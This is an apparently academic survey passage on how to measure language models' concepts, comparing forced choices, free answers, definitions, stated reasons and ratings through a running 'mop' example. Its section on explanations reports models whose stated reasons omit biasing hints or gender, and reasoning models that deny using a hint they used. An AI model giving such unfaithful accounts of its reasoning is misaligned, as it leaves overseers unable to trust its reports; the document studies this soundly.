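Competition between names can even make a feature appear to have the opposite of its real effect. Suppose that cropping the photograph hides the poodle's distinctive coat, and the naming rates become 5% for "poodle", 93% for "dog" and 2% for "animal". Showing the coat again lowers "dog" from 93% to 60%. An experimenter who counted only the word "dog" would wrongly conclude that a poodle's coat is evidence against its being a dog. The experimenter should instead count every name that implies the category, so that "poodle" counts as "dog" and "string mop"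 counts as "mop". "Poodle" and "dog" together make up 98% of answers with or without the coat, so the coat makes no difference to how often the animal is categorised as a dog.

This doesn't work for names such as "squeegee", which neither imply "mop" nor clearly exclude it. For these, the experimenter can add an intermediate question, showing the model a list of the names it produced and asking which fits best. If the model chooses "squeegee" most often both in free naming and from the list, and also accepts "mop" in the yes/no question, competition between the names is enough to explain the mismatch. If the model picks "mop" from the list but rarely produces it unprompted, seeing the word must have affected its choice.

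### The generator-validator gap

In computer science, the *generator-validator gap* is a mismatch between the answers a model produces and the answers it accepts. An earlier method measured it by collecting the model's most likely answers and checking how many the model then accepted. This leaves out names the model rarely produces, such as "animal" for a poodle.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, define the gap by correlation instead. They take a large set of pairs, such as "bee" and "insect", and compute two scores for each:

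validator score = ln(p("yes") / p("no"))

generator score = ln(p(answer) / (1 − p(answer)))

The validator score comes from a question such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?" The generator score comes from an unfinished sentence such as "A poodle is a kind of", and measures how probable "mammal" is as the next word. A higher correlation between the two scores across all pairs means a smaller gap.

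For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024, the correlation was 0.764. Half of the pairs were true and half false, and the correlation was only 0.548 among the true pairs and 0.451 among the false ones. Much of the overall correlation therefore arises because both scores separate true pairs from false ones. If the average true pair scored three standard deviations above the average false pair on both measures, the overall correlation would be 0.69 even with no correlation within either group.

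Two of their examples show why a single correlation is hard to interpret. The model agreed that poodles are mammals, but "mammal" was an unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of", ranking 554th among all the pairs. The low rank may only reflect competition from "dog", which is a much more natural way to finish the sentence. Competition can't explain the other example, in which "fruit" was the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answered no to "Do you think olives are fruit?" The two prompts may have brought out different senses of "fruit", one botanical and one culinary, in which case the model has two concepts for one word.

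Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues then trained the model to rank its yes/no answers in the same order as its generated ones. The correlation rose to 0.942 overall and to almost 0.9 within each group. However, the yes/no answers became slightly worse at separating true pairs from false ones, scoring 93.5 instead of 97.0 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Some loss is expected if the training makes the model less confident that a poodle is a mammal merely because "mammal" is an unusual thing to say.

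### Separating what is correct from what gets said

*Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same lead author, takes competition into account. It describes an idealised agent that answers questions with several correct answers. The agent has a set of beliefs about which answers are correct and a rule, π, for choosing which correct answer to give.

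A complete belief, v, marks every possible answer as correct or incorrect. The agent may be unsure, so it gives each v a probability p(v). It then accepts and produces an answer y with these probabilities:

p(accept y) = sum of p(v) over every v in which y is correct

p(produce y) = sum of p(v) × π(y given v) over the same v

In the poodle example, suppose the agent believes there is a 98% chance that the photograph shows a real poodle, so that all three names are correct, and a 2% chance that it shows a toy, so that none of them is. The agent then accepts each name with a probability of 0.98. If π gives "poodle", "dog" and "animal" weights of 0.38, 0.60 and 0.02, the agent produces them with probabilities of about 0.37, 0.59 and 0.02, and produces "toy" with the remaining 0.02. One set of beliefs therefore gives almost exactly the numbers that looked inconsistent.

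The acceptance probability can be recovered from what the agent produces, but this takes a second question that asks for an *incorrect* answer. The probability of producing y when asked for a correct answer is p(accept y) times the average of π(y) when y is correct. The probability of producing y when asked for an incorrect answer is 1 − p(accept y) times the average rate at which the agent picks y when it is incorrect. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives

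p(accept y) / (1 − p(accept y)) = [p(produce y when asked for a correct answer) / p(produce y when asked for an incorrect answer)] × r

Here r is the rate at which the agent says y when y is incorrect and a wrong answer is wanted, divided by the rate at which it says y when y is correct and a right answer is wanted. If the agent says a common word equally often in both situations, r is 1. The table applies the formula to the poodle, assuming r is 1.

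| | Produced when asked for a correct name | Produced when asked for an incorrect name | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | 0.3724 | 0.0076 | 49 |
| dog | 0.5880 | 0.0120 | 49 |
| animal | 0.0196 | 0.0004 | 49 |

The agent produces "dog" thirty times as often as "animal", but the ratio is 49 for all three names, which equals the odds of acceptance, 0.98/0.02.

Language models only roughly resemble this agent, but the correction still helps. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues had Gemma-2-9b-it complete sentences such as "An example of a fruit is a" for the ten categories in Rosch's original experiments, and compared the scores with the model's yes/no answers. The raw correlation was 0.315. Subtracting the log of the word's probability as an incorrect answer raised it to 0.480. A simpler correction, which subtracts the log of the word's probability without any question, raised it to 0.500. Part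 of the apparent inconsistency therefore arose because some words are more common than others. Even after correction, the two scores share only about a quarter of their variance.

The simpler correction can also do harm. On a programming test, it lowered the correlation for a larger model from 0.341 to 0.224. It is also hard to check that r is close to 1, and models get little practice at giving wrong answers on request. A more basic difficulty with a concept like "mop" is that the agent treats every answer as either correct or incorrect, whereas a bundle of waxed cloth may just be a poor example of a mop.

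### Whether producing an answer is harder than choosing one

When a question has only one correct answer, competition between correct answers cannot explain a mismatch between forced choices and free answers. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, argue that a model can also fail to produce an answer for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. They borrow the idea from developmental psychology. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the name.

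Experimenters can use the same next-token probabilities to score a language model's forced choice or to generate a free answer, but the free answer is a harder test. In one of Hu and Frank's problems, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, although $3 is the tempting answer. In the forced choice, the model succeeds if it gives $1.50 a higher probability than $3. In a free answer, it has to write $1.50 rather than anything else. The smallest models gave the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but gave other answers much higher probabilities than both.

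Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on trick questions and on puzzles with patterns of digits. On the puzzles, the models did better with forced choices than with free answers, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The trend on the trick questions was similar but not statistically significant. When Hu and Frank followed one model through its training, its forced choices improved earlier than its free answers.

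This is usually taken to mean that forced choice reveals abilities that production hides, but it could also mean that forced choice overstates them. A small model that ranks $1.50 above $3 but would write neither if answering freely has shown very little understanding of the problem. A model that prefers "mop" to "broom" for the plastic bags, but would call them a "bin bag holder", has not shown much of a concept of a mop.

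*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) reports the opposite pattern. Models often outdid people at producing text and images, but did worse than people when they had to choose between candidates or answer questions about generated content. Performance on the two kinds of task was also more closely linked in people than in GPT-4. Hu and Frank suggest that the study's multiple-choice questions may have been hard because some of the wrong options were designed to mislead. Which format is easier can depend on the wrong options. Choosing "mop" over "hammer" takes less knowledge than producing the word, but choosing it over "squeegee" may take more.

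Later work on factual questions supports the same point about models that check answers. *UQ* (2025) found that, on hard questions, models improved faster at checking answers than at producing them. But the model that was best at producing answers was not always best at checking them, and OpenAI's o3 checked answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Measured accuracy at checking answers also depends on how often the proposed answers are wrong, which *The Future of Facts* (2026) includes as a separate quantity in its definition of the gap. A hypothetical model that accepts 95% of true statements and 30% of false ones would be 95% accurate when every statement is true and 70% accurate when every statement is false. Comparing accuracy can therefore show a gap in either direction, depending on the mix of true and false statements. Comparing the effect of a feature, as in the paired design, is less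 sensitive to that mix.

### Shape and texture in choices and captions

The best-known paired comparison of this kind used the images whose shape and texture belong to different categories, such as the cat with an elephant's skin. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed 1,200 of them to vision-language models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. In the forced choice, the models picked one of 16 categories. In the open task, the prompt was "Describe the image. Keep your response short." A separate model then assigned each caption to the category whose name was closest to it in meaning.

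| Average over models that did both tasks | Forced choice | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 61.6% | 63.9% |
| Answers that matched the shape or the texture | 78.9% | 71.0% |

People have a shape bias of 96% on these images. The models' averages on the two tasks are close, which suggests that the same preference drives both, but some individual models differed more between tasks. Gemini, among others, hardly changed, while the shape bias of other models depended strongly on the task, and one fell as low as 38.2% in captions. For models that varied this much, a measured shape bias applies only to the task used to measure it.

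Coding the captions adds uncertainty. Fewer captions matched either cue because many were too general to mention any of the 16 categories, but the method still assigned these to the nearest category. It also had to choose one category for a caption that mentioned both a cat and an elephant. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) also found that textured backgrounds lower shape-bias scores. The textured backgrounds here make the level of the scores less certain than the comparison between tasks, since both tasks used the same images.

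The earlier comparison had both removed the options and asked for a description. In their 2026 study of other cue conflicts, Gavrikov and colleagues separated these two changes. They gave Qwen3.5-9B the usual list of 16 categories, an open question asking only for the object's name, and a request for a one-sentence caption. With the open question, every preference kept its direction and most changed by only a few percentage points. The largest changes were drops in the preferences for the upper of two pictures and for a pictured object over a printed word.

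The captions also agreed with the forced choices, except when two pictures were side by side or one above the other. In those layouts, the captions almost always mentioned the left or upper picture first. Gavrikov and colleagues counted the first object mentioned as the model's choice, but descriptions tend to follow reading order, so the order of mention is weak evidence of preference. In the outcome table's terms, position had a large effect in free answers because it determined word order.

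Captions can also show whether the model recognised the object it didn't choose, which a forced choice can't. For pictures placed next to each other, and for words printed over objects, the captions of all four models tested mentioned at least 92% of what was there. For images that merged several pictures by colour or frequency content, they mentioned only 38% to 75%. A model that always picks the same cue in those merged images may have no preference and just not recognise the other one.

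Changing the options in a forced choice affected the answers as much as removing the options did. When Qwen3.5-9B could choose only between the two objects in the image, its preference for the upper picture fell from 62.3% to 50.4%, while its preference for objects over printed words stayed close to 88%. Strong preferences held in every format this study tested, but some weak ones disappeared even between one forced choice and another.

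### Thirty concepts and three tasks

The most direct evidence that a model's concepts might change with the task comes from a 2023 paper, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues took 30 concepts, half of them reptiles and amphibians and half tools, and measured their similarity in three ways: listing and then verifying features, judging triplets, and rating the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7. Each task produced a three-dimensional map of the concepts. The researchers then rotated and rescaled the maps to fit each other, and calculated how much of the variation in one map the other accounted for.

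| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and triplets | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Features and ratings | 0.84 | less than 0.5 |
| Triplets and ratings | 0.72 | less than 0.5 |

The human figures are more impressive because the features came from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium, while the other judgements came from Americans more than a decade later. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that people have a stable core of meaning that supports many tasks, and that GPT-3 may lack one.

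The table also allows a narrower conclusion, that GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale, much as a small model may be bad at writing out an answer that it would recognise. GPT-3's features and triplets agreed with each other as well as people's triplets and ratings did, and only its ratings disagreed with the rest. Those ratings also matched people's answers poorly. They accounted for 51% of the variation in the human ratings, 32% in the human features and 14% in the human triplets, whereas GPT-3's features accounted for 78% or more in all three.

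This is also not quite a comparison of forced choices with free answers, because about 90% of the features behind that map came from forced choices. GPT-3's own lists filled 786 cells in the table of concepts and features, and 7,845 were filled after the experimenters asked it a yes/no question about every cell. The map from its unverified lists agreed less well with the other maps, but those lists came from only five runs per concept, so some of that disagreement is probably noise.

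Nobody appears to have repeated this three-task comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. The study closest in design is *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two tasks on the same 5,000 nouns. In the forced-choice task, the model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In the free-association task, it gave five words in response to a noun. Each task yielded over 600 answers per noun in each model, and the two tasks together took more than 17.5 million trials.

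Schiekiera and colleagues compared each task with the models' hidden states and found that forced choices matched them more closely. They did not report how well the two tasks agreed with each other. They attribute the closer match to free answers being spread across too many different words. In the forced choice, every noun is an option for every other noun exactly once, so any two nouns can be compared on the same set of options. In free association, to take an invented example, "mop" might produce "bucket", "floor" and "dirt", while "sponge" produces "dishes", "water" and "soap". The two lists have no word in common, so their measured similarity is zero, although the model might well choose "sponge" as the closest match for "mop" in a forced choice. Two tasks can thus give different similarities between the same concepts even if the model's knowledge is the same in both.

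*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison, using values instead of categories. It tested 35 model configurations on 5,144 situations, asking the models to rate responses in isolation, to choose between conflicting ones and to answer freely. Only 17 configurations gave usable data on behaviour, and in 10 of these the relation between ratings and choices held across all four sources of situations. A model's value profile carried over best from ratings to choices, and less well to free text. One would expect this pattern if tasks with fixed answers resemble each other more than they resemble open ones, whatever the subject.

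### No common core, or different measurements?

Disagreement between tasks has two broad explanations. The model may have no single concept behind its answers and construct one for each question, or it may have a single concept and the tasks measure different aspects of it.

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues support the view that there is no core by pointing out that a model's vector for "mop" depends on the surrounding text, so a change in the instructions could reorganise its concepts. But a vector can change with context and still keep much of its content, so this needn't happen. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from LLaMA3-70B to predict people's similarity judgements, categories and ratings of objects on particular features. One kind of representation contained enough information for all three. This counts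 against the idea that nothing in the model could support its own answers in three tasks, though it doesn't show that those answers draw on this information.

People's answers can also vary more between tasks than language models' answers do. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) compared networks of free associations, definitions and category relations. The three networks had clearly different structures in people, but in some language models category relations were weak and often looked like associations. The greater variation in people was a sign of richer knowledge. Whether people seem to have one core of meaning therefore depends on which tasks the experimenter compares. In a model, agreement between tasks can be a bad sign if both answers come from word association.

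Most of the known disagreement fits the view that the tasks measure different things. Agreement rose when Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues corrected for how common a word is. Strong visual preferences persisted when an open question replaced the list, and GPT-3's odd results came mostly from one task. But the case for this view is incomplete, because much of the generator-validator gap remained after the correction. A model that finishes "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit" and then denies that olives are fruit may be using two different rules for what counts as fruit.

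We can use the paired design to decide between the explanations for a particular word. Suppose that a non-absorbent head makes the model less likely to answer "yes" to "Is this a mop?" but doesn't change how often it produces a name that implies a mop. If the names do change when the model chooses from a list of its own answers, competition had hidden the effect. If they still don't change, neither answer's rate is near its limit, and the difference between the two effects is larger than the difference between two wordings, then absorbency affects the model's yes/no answer but not its use of "mop" as a name.

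## Comparing a model's stated definitions and reasons with its judgements

Asking a model what makes something a mop is much quicker than inferring it from hundreds of answers about cloth, plastic bags and blotting paper, but the model's answer may not match its category judgements. How to check the answer depends on what the experimenter asked.

| Question | What the answer claims | How to check it |
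|---|---|---|
| What is a mop? | a general rule | see whether the model's judgements of new items follow the rule |
| Why did you say this isn't a mop? | which features decided one judgement | change those features in that item |
| How much did material and purpose each matter, from 0 to 100? | the weight of each feature | estimate the weights from many judgements |

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

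Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can apply the concepts they define. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, zero-sum games and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to classify examples, generate an example under extra constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

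| Task | Published failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers to get their published rate for classifying, so guessing between yes and no gives a rate of 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical blog post, halves all three published rates, although the other two had not been doubled.

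They argue that a definition is a good test for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. A model that defines the haiku correctly and then writes a bad one doesn't match any of these human misunderstandings. The blog post objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study never gave its tasks to people. These are fair objections to the comparison with people, but they don't change the finding that a correct definition from one of these models was a poor guide to how it would apply the concept.

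It is less clear that the models lacked the concepts. In game theory, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of examples but failed 63% of the generation tasks. Some of those tasks required a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing). A model can have the concept of Pareto optimality and still fail to build such a table, much as Hu and Frank's small models could choose the right answer without being able to write it.

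Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite problem with psychological biases. It made no errors in generating or editing examples, but it misclassified 31% of Reddit posts when deciding whether the writer showed a given bias. The correct answers were the majority votes of three psychologists, and the posts were often open to interpretation. A model that can produce examples that experts accept probably has some grasp of the concept, and its errors may come from how it interprets the posts.

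Suppose a model defines a mop as having an absorbent head, but classifies the bundle of waxed cloth as a mop. To help find the source of the mismatch, the experimenter can ask, in separate conversations, whether waxed cloth absorbs water and whether a mop with a non-absorbent head is still a mop. If the model answers that waxed cloth is absorbent, it may be following its definition but be wrong about wax. If it answers that waxed cloth isn't absorbent, its definition doesn't govern its use of the word.

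Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's answers were consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Each model produced examples and non-examples of a concept, then judged them in a new query. GPT-4o's judgements contradicted its earlier answers in 32% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in about 31%, and those of o3-mini, a reasoning model, in under 2%.

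*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended this check to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging a valid example they had produced, 0.78 for a list of a concept's attributes and 0.60 for a list of examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 31% would be 0.39 on this scale, though the two studies used different concepts. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on its own invalid examples. A model that lacked the concept would score about 0, so a score this far below chance suggests that Mistral Large misinterpreted one of the two prompts.

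A model can be consistent in this way and still be wrong. In a medical test, the more self-consistent models reproduced more of the errors that physicians had identified. This matters less for finding out which concept a model relies on, because a model that consistently applies an odd definition of "mop" still shows which concept it is using.

### Testing the reason for one judgement

To test a stated reason, the experimenter changes only the feature the model named and measures how much the judgement changes. Features the model didn't name need to be tested the same way, because a stated reason can be true and still leave out the feature that most affected the judgement.

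Miles Turpin and colleagues drew attention to such omissions in 2023. They gave models ambiguous questions about two people and added weak evidence that could make either person the more plausible answer. The models used this evidence to justify choices that reflected social bias. In other tests, the prompt included text that suggested an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that this text shifted the models' answers, although their reasoning never mentioned it. It also reports that later reasoning models sometimes denied having seen a hint they had used.

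In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) turned the comparison into a general method. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to say whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, in 70% of runs. Its explanations often cited age and skills, but never gender.

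The method gives each feature two scores. One is the average share of explanations that cite the feature as an influence, across the original and altered versions of the question. The other is the feature's effect on the answers:

effect = sum over the possible answers of p(new) × ln(p(new) / p(old))

Here p(old) is an answer's probability before the feature changes, and p(new) is its probability afterwards. If the feature has several alternative values, the effects are averaged. The explanations are *faithful* to the extent that the two scores correlate across features. In this invented example, the model originally calls the object a mop 95% of the time.

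| Feature changed | New rate of "yes" | Effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbent head | 30% | 1.50 | 20% |
| Long handle | 85% | 0.07 | 90% |
| Made for mopping | 90% | 0.02 | 5% |

The correlation is −0.32. The model usually explains its answer by the handle, which hardly matters, and seldom mentions absorbency, which matters most.

Matton and colleagues used 30 questions about social situations and 30 from medical exams, with 50 responses to each version.

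| Faithfulness | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

With so few questions, the uncertainty is large and the ranking of the models may not be reliable. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked who was generally incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, though, the model often chose the man who had asked for help. Wealth had an effect of 0.64 but appeared in none of the explanations, while the men's tasks had an effect of 0.03 and appeared in all of them. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid such choices when a question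 mentions social identity.

Changing one feature at a time can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. Suppose a model calls something a mop if it is absorbent *or* made for mopping. An ordinary mop is both, so removing either property alone doesn't change the model's judgement, and an explanation that cites both would seem unfaithful. The experimenter has to remove both to see that they matter.

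### Predicting other judgements from an explanation

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid this problem by allowing two features to change at once. They also ask something different of an explanation, namely whether it helps an observer to predict the model's answers to similar cases. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short profiles to classify, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted each model's answer to a slightly different profile, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

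gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%. Every model's explanations raised accuracy on average, with gains from 11% to 37%. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 36% and a noise ceiling of 78%.

An explanation might help simply because it is sensible, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family.

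| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations did better in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage was small, since about nine tenths of the gain was available from a model that knew only the question and the answer. A well-informed outsider may therefore be able to guess most of what a model's explanation reveals about its use of "mop".

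Explanations can also mislead. In 6% to 15% of cases for the ten models with published figures, all five predictors were wrong after being given the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders reversed, it swerved, so anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that decision wrongly.

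### Reported weights

Asking how much each feature mattered gives a claim that the experimenter can compare with numbers. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had versions of GPT-5, Qwen3 and Ministral choose between two options, such as two drugs, and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high. From 400 problems per theme, they estimated a weight for each attribute with a *logistic regression*:

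ln(p(A) / p(B)) = constant + sum of (weight × difference between A and B)

An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight times the difference between the options on that attribute. If absorbency has a weight of 1.5 and handle length 0.5 (invented numbers), a one-step difference in absorbency contributes 1.5 and a two-step difference in handle length contributes 1.0, so absorbency contributes more to the choice.

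The fitted weights predicted 80% of choices on new problems, but the attribute that the language model named matched the estimated driver only 61% of the time. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Freedman and Toni used the driver of the choice that the regression predicted, but the language model chose the other option in a fifth of cases. If it named an attribute that favoured its actual choice, it could hardly match in those cases, and leaving them out would raise the agreement to about 76%. However, the chosen option could be better on at most three of the four attributes, so guessing among the attributes that favoured it would be right at least a third of the time.

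Freedman and Toni also tested 314 cases in which the attribute the model named as its reason differed from the one a regression estimated to drive its choice. Removing the estimated driver changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36%. The regression was the better guide to what the model relied on, but the named attribute often affected the choice too.

A model can also report its weights correctly by using common sense, since most people would guess that a mop should be absorbent. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) ruled this out by training models to use weights that nobody could guess. They invented 100 decision-makers, each facing a different kind of choice, and gave each random weights from −100 to +100 for five attributes. One might prefer small flats with low ceilings, for example. They then trained GPT-4o and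 GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights.

The models' later choices followed the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table shows how these reports correlated with the weights estimated from the models' choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
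|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original, untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Judging by the untrained models' reports, common sense was little help, so the trained models must have had some information about their own weights. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, as the reports account for only about 29% of the variation. Training models to report accurately also improved their reports about choices that the experimenters had not trained, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may, as a side effect, have taught the models to describe the preference.

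That side effect doesn't always occur. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate flips of biased coins. For coins whose bias the training never stated, the model's reports of its own rate of heads were less accurate than using a single average figure for every coin. The researchers then rewarded reports that predicted the model's flips, which largely fixed the problem, including for coins left out of the reward training. The same method can instead change a model's behaviour to fit its explanations. This may be useful for safety, but someone studying the original model's concept of a mop would then be measuring the changed model's concept.

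### When a self-report counts as evidence

An untested stated reason is a hypothesis, and often a good one, because the model may mention a feature that the experimenter hadn't considered. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe researchers who treat a model's rationales as support for their results. One study they review tested a strategy that a language model had described, by turning it into a new cognitive model and measuring how well that predicted behaviour. The waxed cloth and the blotting paper allow the same kind of test for the stated reason "a mop needs an absorbent head".

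The model can also propose the test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to change their own classification of it, and larger models succeeded more often. For the plastic bags, the experimenter could ask the model for the smallest change that would make the object a mop, then present the altered object in a new conversation. If the model replaces the bags with cotton towels and then judges the new object to be a mop, the change was enough, but the experimenter still needs to test material and absorbency separately because both changed.

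The judgement should come from a conversation that doesn't ask for reasons, because asking for them can change the judgement. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) found that models classified images less accurately when they also had to explain their decisions.

A model's self-reports count as evidence once they have a record of predicting its judgements on similar items better than another model's guesses do. For example, if a model's reported feature weights have matched its judgements of brooms, sponges and buckets, its report about mops deserves some trust. That record doesn't automatically carry over to other models, tasks or kinds of explanation, since Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that faithfulness varied with all three. An experimenter who has no reason to trust a report except that it sounds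 right still has to test it, for instance by changing the mop's head and asking the model again.

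## Testing whether the answers reflect a stable disposition

Suppose a model is asked in 100 runs whether Jane's plastic bags on a stick are a mop, and it answers no every time. Saying that it has a *disposition* to deny that they are a mop means predicting its answers under wordings and in contexts that nobody has tried yet. That prediction can still be wrong, for instance if the model says yes when asked "Does this count as a mop?"

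If the claim concerns a feature, the feature's effect must stay the same across wordings, but the rate of "yes" can vary. Suppose that under one wording a model classes an ordinary mop as a mop 95% of the time and a mop with a non-absorbent head as one 30% of the time, and that under a stricter wording the rates are 80% and 8% (invented numbers). The difference in log odds is 3.8 under both wordings, so absorbency matters just as much under the stricter wording, even though the model says "yes" less often.

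A claim that a model has a disposition must also state the conditions it covers, such as "in English, in a new conversation, with no assigned persona". The table lists what an experimenter can vary besides the order of the options.

| What varies | Example | When a different answer would be reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | the identical question again | when the object is a borderline case |
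| Wording | "Would you call this a mop?" | when the new wording asks something else, such as whether the object could serve as a mop |
| Preceding conversation | a chat about the weather comes first | when the conversation bears on what counts as a mop |
| Persona | the model answers as a professional cleaner | when such a person uses the word differently |
| Language | the question in Spanish, with *fregona* | when the two words cover different objects |
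| Reasoning | the model reasons before it answers | when the reasoning turns up a relevant fact |
| Model version | the company's next release | always, since it is a different network |

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), Friedman and Duede recommend *severe tests*, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. Suppose the model denies the name under all ten new wordings picked at random from a large set. If only half of the wordings in the set produced a "no", ten out of ten would do so about 0.1% of the time, so the test is severe against that possibility. If 80% of them did, it would happen about 11% of the time, and the test would need thirty wordings to reduce that to about 0.1%.

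### Splitting the variation into parts

When several models rate the same items several times, an experimenter can estimate how much of the variation comes from each source. The largest study of this kind is by Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales from psychology (called norms), such as how concrete a word is or how masculine or feminine. Each model rated each word five times on each scale, which gave 74.9 million ratings. Their model of a single rating is

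rating = mean + word + model + model-by-word + residual

An invented example, using objects instead of words, shows what each term means. The numbers are average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well the name "mop" fits.

| | String mop | Plastic bags |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 3 |
| Model B | 6 | 1 |

The mean is 4. The string mop averages 6 and the bags average 2, so the terms for the objects are +2 and −2. Model A averages 4.5 and model B 3.5, so the terms for the models are +0.5 and −0.5. The predicted score for model A on the bags is therefore 4 − 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Model A's average for the bags is 3, and the extra 0.5 is the model-by-object term, the amount by which model A scores the bags higher than its generally higher scores explain. If one of model A's five answers about the bags is a 4, its difference of 1 from that average is the residual, which covers variation between repetitions.

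A term's share is its variance divided by the total variance. In Kriegmair and Wulff's data, the word accounted for 32.1% on average, the part on which the models agreed. The model-by-word term accounted for 16.9%, leaving about half for the models' general leanings and noise. The model-by-word share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. Simulated data without a model-by-word term produced a share of less than 0.033%, so the result isn't a by-product of the method.

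These differences between models were also consistent across scales. A model's own deviations on the other 13 scales predicted its deviations on a given scale better than another model's did, explaining 1.7 to 3.4 times as much of the variation.

The method removes a model's tendency to rate everything high or low, but not its tendency to use the ends of the scale. In the example, model B may differ from model A only in spreading its ratings of the bags more widely. Some of the 16.9% could come from this tendency. Kriegmair and Wulff also asked about properties of words, not about which things belong to a category. The scale for masculine and feminine words comes closest to a category judgement, and it had the largest differences between models.

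### Why repetitions are not enough

Kriegmair and Wulff used only one prompt for each scale (two for positivity, which they combined), so the model-by-word term includes both a model's general tendency to rate a word unusually and its unusual response to that word in that prompt. They leave open whether the differences would persist in other contexts.

The remedy is to ask each question in several wordings and add wording to the model:

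rating = mean + word + model + wording + (model-by-word) + (word-by-wording) + (model-by-wording) + (model-by-word-by-wording) + residual

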